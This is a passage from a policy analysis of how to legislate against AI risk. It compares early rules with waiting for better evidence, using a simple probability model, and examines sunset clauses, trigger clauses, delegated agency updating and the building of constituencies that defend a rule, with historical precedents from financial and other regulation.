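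The main objection to quick action is that frightened legislators use whatever text is at hand. Romano traces the costly audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to a 1991 law on banks, which Congress extended to public companies without analyzing whether it would suit all of them. Supporters can reply that some duties, such as reporting serious accidents and protecting whistleblowers, are hard to get badly wrong because they would be useful whichever danger turned out to matter most. The reply is less convincing for a licensing system, where a mistake about which models to cover could block harmless products or let dangerous ones through.

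The case for waiting is that legislators would learn more about the risks. Gersen, citing research in psychology, notes that people often overestimate risks that are new, vivid or catastrophic. In a year or two, legislators might know which AI capabilities attackers actually use, and could leave out duties that address imaginary ones. But time and expertise don't guarantee a good rule. International regulators worked on the Basel II agreement on bank capital from 1998 to 2004, without a banking crisis of their own to rush them. Romano argues that the Basel rules still contributed to the 2008 crisis by encouraging banks around the world to hold large amounts of mortgage debt.

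If legislators promise only to act when the evidence improves, nobody can tell when the waiting should end. Supporters of waiting can address this by naming the evidence they are waiting for. For example, a legislature could decide to act when government testers find that a model can break into a well-defended company network unaided. But even a specific plan is dangerous if the first evidence could be an irreversible disaster.

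Keeping drafts ready removes the need to predict the public mood. If windows usually close before experts can write a law from scratch, a finished draft may decide whether anything passes. Romano's criticism applies most directly to this approach, since she blames bad financial laws on ready-made proposals. However, the 1991 audit rule caused trouble because Congress applied it to companies its drafters did not have in mind. People preparing AI bills can reduce that risk by writing separate drafts for different incidents, such as the theft of a model or the escape of an AI agent, and revising them every year. The EU's crypto regulation, which was nearly ready when FTX collapsed, is an encouraging example. Even with drafts ready, people remain unprotected until a window opens, and the incident that opens it may be one nobody wrote a draft for.

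### How much better a later rule must be

To compare acting now with waiting, suppose that a dangerous AI capability arrives at a constant yearly rate *a*, that the legislature repeals a rule passed now at rate *h*, and that new policy windows open at rate *w*. A rate of 0.2 means an average wait of five years.

A rule passed now is useful only if the capability arrives before repeal. In any short period, the chances of arrival and repeal are in the ratio *a* to *h*, so the chance that arrival comes first is:

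P(now) = a / (a + h)

A legislature that waits needs a window to open before the capability arrives, which has probability w/(w + a). The capability must then arrive before repeal of the new rule, which has its own repeal rate, h₂:

P(later) = w / (w + a) × a / (a + h₂)

For illustration, let a = 0.2, h = 0.1, h₂ = 0.05 and w = 0.25. On average, the capability is then five years away, a window opens every four years, an early rule lasts ten years, and a later, better-made rule lasts twenty. Nobody has measured these rates for AI.

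The rule passed now has a 0.67 chance of being in force when the capability arrives, and the later rule has a 0.44 chance. The later rule must therefore be 1.5 times as effective to provide the same expected protection. If the rule passed now would prevent 40% of the harm, the later rule would have to prevent 60%.

The result depends heavily on how soon the capability is likely to arrive. The table changes only that assumption.

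| Average time until the capability arrives | Chance that a rule passed now is in force | Chance that a later rule is in force | How effective the later rule must be, relative to the early one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 times |
| 2 years | 0.83 | 0.30 | 2.8 times |
| 5 years | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.5 times |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.05 times |
| 20 years | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.8 times |

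Legislating now and waiting break even if dangerous capabilities are about 11 years away. Someone who expects them within two years should accept a fairly crude rule now, while someone who expects them in twenty should usually wait. People who disagree about when to legislate may therefore disagree about how fast AI will progress.

When the capability is five years away, greater durability does little to make up for the later rule's delay. Even if nobody could ever repeal the rule, its chance of being in force when the capability arrives would be only 0.56, because the capability would come before the next window 44% of the time. For the later rule to match the early one's 0.67, windows would have to open about once a year. The later rule also depends on legislators having a draft ready. If they wasted half the windows because they had no draft, the rule's chance would fall from 0.44 to 0.31.

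The assumed 10% annual repeal rate for an early rule is probably too high if it covers only outright repeal. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer 2013) cites a finding by Berry, Burden and Howell that a federal spending program has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, an early AI rule would have a 0.95 chance of being in force. But 10% may be reasonable if "repeal" includes erosion so severe that the rule no longer protects anyone.

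Delaying a law's duties can undo much of the benefit of passing it early. If duties began 18 months after passage, as most would under the SAFE AI Act, the early rule's chance of being in force would drop from 0.67 to 0.43, slightly below the chance for a later rule that takes effect at once.

The calculation leaves out the cost of compliance. With the illustrative rates, companies would follow the early rule for an average of 3.3 years before the capability arrived or the legislature repealed the rule. Under the later strategy, they would follow it for an average of 2.2 years, counting cases in which no rule passes as zero. An expensive rule would therefore have to prevent more harm to justify an early start.

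The formulas also assume that a legislature can pass only one rule. If it could pass another whenever a window opened after a repeal, the chances would rise to 0.83 for acting now and 0.50 for waiting, assuming that every later rule had the lower repeal rate. This makes early action look somewhat better, but the advantage would shrink if a weak early law made legislators less willing to pass a stronger one, as Hashim feared with Anthropic's draft bill.

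The case for waiting and preparing is stronger when surprises create new chances to legislate. The formulas treat the arrival of the capability as the deadline, but Claude Mythos Preview led to new restrictions without first causing a catastrophe. A legislature with a good draft gets another chance if the first dangerous model serves as a warning, but that chance comes too late if the model causes the disaster. The real rates also change over time, as Ragusa found for repeal.

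### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It guards mainly against the problem described by Romano's iron law, in which a hasty mistake stays in force because repeal is so difficult. The US Constitution uses a similar device for the army, which Congress can't fund for more than two years at a time. Gersen recounts Alexander Hamilton's argument that this limit would make Congress reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

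Gersen favors temporary laws when a risk is new. Legislators can respond to a scare without committing permanently, then decide again once they know more, much as venture capitalists fund a start-up in stages. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest if they must return to the same legislators in a few years. Gersen expects a temporary law to be easier to pass than a permanent one. If its term is short, he also expects it to be less likely to face early repeal, because opponents can wait for it to expire. But he acknowledges that legislators may think less carefully about a temporary law. If they got the law right the first time, the expiry date mainly gives opponents another chance to end it.

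Romano proposes that major financial laws expire after five or six years unless renewed. The original law would state what to measure, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. Congress and the president would appoint independent experts to review the law and recommend renewal, revision or repeal. If the responsible committees did nothing, the recommendation would go automatically to a vote of the full House and Senate. In her 2014 postscript, Romano adds that an expiry date might reduce lobbying over the detailed rules, because everyone would know they had a second chance to make their case.

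Coffee objects that the financial industry would dominate such a review. Romano replies that hearings and votes are more visible than agency decisions, which Coffee himself says banks use to weaken laws. She also notes that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby on the other side. Her second point applies less to AI safety, which has no comparably rich and long-established defenders.

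Evidence on whether sunset clauses improve laws is limited. Romano counts 35 states that adopted sunset reviews of their agencies in the late 1970s. The assessments she cites were mostly positive, finding that reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved others. Several states abandoned the reviews because legislators lacked the time and staff. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes how legislators can use the reviews as a bargaining tool to take influence over agencies away from the executive. Kysar (2011) disputes the main benefit claimed for sunset clauses, arguing that they tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

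Congress has renewed some temporary federal laws and let others lapse. It renewed most of the temporary parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 antiterrorism law, in March 2006. It renewed the 1978 law on independent counsels several times before letting it lapse. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which Congress set up in 1974 with an expiry date, still exists. But the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons ended after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent. These cases are too few to estimate a renewal rate, but the weapons ban is a worrying precedent for a safety rule because its opponents could end it by blocking renewal, without needing the votes to repeal it.

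With the illustrative rates, a five-year rule that Congress never renewed would have a 0.52 chance of being in force when the capability arrived, compared with 0.67 for a permanent rule. A sunset would therefore be worth accepting if it made the bill about 1.3 times as likely to pass. Gersen's argument implies that opponents might leave the rule alone until it expired, in which case its chance would be 0.63, only slightly lower than a permanent rule's. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can also affect behavior after it expires, when nobody can enforce it. For example, an AI company might keep a testing team that the law had made it hire, although it would have less reason to keep the most expensive tests.

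A legislature can require the review without risking accidental expiry. Romano describes an earlier proposal by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, under which a program would continue if Congress failed to adopt the reviewers' recommendation. Breyer worried that under an ordinary sunset a minority could end a program that most members supported. His version gives legislators less reason to act, so more mistakes would survive. For a rule against catastrophic harm, keeping some mistakes is probably a better risk than letting the rule lapse through inattention.

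### Trigger clauses

A trigger clause applies a duty only once a stated condition holds. This helps avoid making companies pay for protection from a danger that hasn't appeared. It also lets a legislature act early in a policy window while leaving the most expensive duties dormant. People who disagree about AI progress can support the same clause, since those who expect slow progress expect the clause to cost little.

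Most AI laws that apply only above a threshold base it on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can calculate this amount before training begins, and outsiders can estimate it roughly. But it measures danger only indirectly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, and reasoning models improve by using more computation after training. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a dangerous model now and cover many harmless ones a few years later, when large training runs have become common.

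A capability threshold measures the danger more directly. A law could require stronger security for any model that completes a realistic cyberattack without human help. But someone has to design and run the test, and a developer that tests its own model has a financial reason to make the test lenient. Legislators may also struggle to choose the right condition years in advance. Gersen notes that investors can probably set milestones for a start-up more easily than legislators can for a policy.

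AI companies have tried a voluntary version in their safety frameworks, called an if-then commitment, in which a company promises to add certain protections or stop if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic put one into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. This is useful evidence that a company can act on a trigger while test results are still uncertain, but much weaker evidence that it would act when doing so would seriously hurt its own interests. Companies' poor record on the promises they made in Seoul is a reason to doubt that they would.

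A dormant duty can lose its political advantage over an ordinary rule if its trigger fails to detect the capability. Suppose a trigger clause reduced opposition enough to halve the yearly repeal rate from 10% to 5%. If the capability were five years away on average, the chance that the rule would still be in force when it arrived would rise from 0.67 to 0.80. But the trigger would have to detect the capability more than five times in six for the clause to beat an ordinary rule.

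A rule may also lack defenders while it is dormant, as Colorado's first AI act did when it was delayed. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a similar weakness in the original Social Security program. Workers began paying its tax in 1937, but retirement benefits were not due to start until 1942. By 1939 Congress was worried enough about the program's popularity to bring the first payments forward to 1940 and make them more generous.

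A law could use two triggers. Developers whose training computation passes a threshold would have to test their models and report the results, and models whose results reach a capability threshold would need expensive protection. The tests would give a regulator regular work from the start, and a poorly chosen computation threshold would do less damage because crossing it would lead only to a test. The law could also count an inconclusive result as reaching the capability threshold, so that a developer would gain nothing from a vague test.

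### Delegated updating

Under delegated updating, a legislature sets the purpose of a rule and lets an agency change details such as thresholds and tests. This guards against a law that stays in force while the technology moves outside its definitions. Parson recommends it when governments must act on weak knowledge. He thinks regulators should sometimes impose broad controls early, with the power to tighten, loosen or redirect them as evidence arrives. Legislatures normally decide which technologies and uses a rule covers, but he would let technical bodies make some of those decisions.

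NIH's revisions of the recombinant DNA guidelines and the California DMV's changes to its driverless-car rules are good evidence that this can work. Both agencies knew their subject well and had a clear area of responsibility.

The same power lets later officials weaken a rule without a legislative vote. Parson acknowledges that delegation raises difficult questions about accountability and how companies can challenge a decision. Romano suspects that legislators often delegate to avoid blame. They can tell voters that they acted, then criticize the agency if the policy fails. She thinks this motive explains how much the Dodd-Frank Act left to agencies better than a sincere wish to gather more information does.

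Delegated rules can fail in court too. The SEC spent more than a decade on its rule about electing company directors, and Dodd-Frank expressly authorized it, but an appeals court struck it down in 2011 because the agency had not properly analyzed the rule's costs and benefits. In 2024 the Supreme Court made agency rules harder to defend by ending the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to change a computation threshold should therefore say so plainly in the statute.

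Romano suggests that agencies use delegated powers to run experiments. A company or group of companies could ask to follow a different rule if it showed that this would do little harm to the law's purpose, and the agency could compare the results before changing the rule for everyone. For example, an AI developer might propose a new kind of safety test and run it alongside the required one. Without that comparison, a waiver would be just an exemption, and granting many of them would erode the rule. Romano also warns that agencies don't readily use such powers. The SEC could have exempted small companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley audits, but Congress eventually had to do it.

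A legislature can limit the damage from a hostile or careless regulator by putting minimum duties in the statute and making it harder to loosen the rules than to tighten them. For example, an agency might be allowed to tighten a test within weeks of a serious incident, but have to publish evidence and wait several months before relaxing it. Some unnecessary duties would stay in force longer as a result. That would be hard to justify for rules that mainly create paperwork, but easier for rules against irreversible harm.

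### Agencies and constituencies that defend a rule

A rule is more likely to survive if weakening it would hurt someone. Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk*, argues that lasting reforms break up the old political arrangements around a policy and create new support for themselves. He studied reforms meant to benefit the general public, often against the wishes of powerful groups. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that most of the reforms Patashnik studied lost much of their force after they passed.

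Patashnik and Zelizer explain several ways reforms fail to build support. The Model Cities program of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing total funding. Each place received too little to care about, and within a few years the program had been absorbed into another source of funding. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but left in place the procedures companies had used to win them, and Congress later created new loopholes. Airline deregulation lasted longer, partly because Congress also abolished the board that had protected airlines from competition.

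A law can pass by a large majority and still be repealed soon after. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to expand Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, and to charge richer members an extra premium of up to $800. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would have to pay the maximum. Congress repealed the law about a year later, although many who turned against it would have gained from it. An AI law whose benefits are hard to see would be vulnerable to the same tactic, so its supporters would need to explain early who pays and how much.

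Laws with widely spread benefits can still acquire defenders. Patashnik and Zelizer cite the Clean Air Act as an example, and say that such laws usually last because they change institutions or create paid work for companies that provide a service. An AI safety law could create paid work for auditors, security firms and testing laboratories. It could also give a public agency its own equipment and experts, who would be harder to replace than a committee that meets twice a year.

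Groups that profit from a safety rule may defend it whether or not it makes anyone safer. Auditors might lobby to keep a checklist that no longer finds any problems, and large developers might defend costly requirements that keep out smaller rivals. Their support makes the rule harder to weaken, but it also makes the rule's mistakes harder to correct.

The evidence for this approach comes mostly from case studies. Patashnik and Zelizer say they are synthesizing existing research, not rigorously testing a theory. They also quote the criticism that researchers in this field have tended to pick policies that did create their own support, which would make the effect look more common than it is. Still, the idea takes little effort to apply. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain that analysts ask whether a proposal can pass but rarely whether it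 will build support afterwards. For the three December bills, asking the second question would mean finding out who employs the evaluators, how soon they start work and whether the public will see any of their findings.

Sunset clauses make it harder to build lasting support for a law. A laboratory has little reason to train evaluators for a law that may expire in five years, and companies may put off changes if they expect the duty to disappear. Legislators could reduce this problem by making the regulator permanent and setting review dates only for particular duties, such as a test or computation threshold. The regulator would then have time to build expertise and support, and companies would have regular chances to show that a duty no longer served its purpose.
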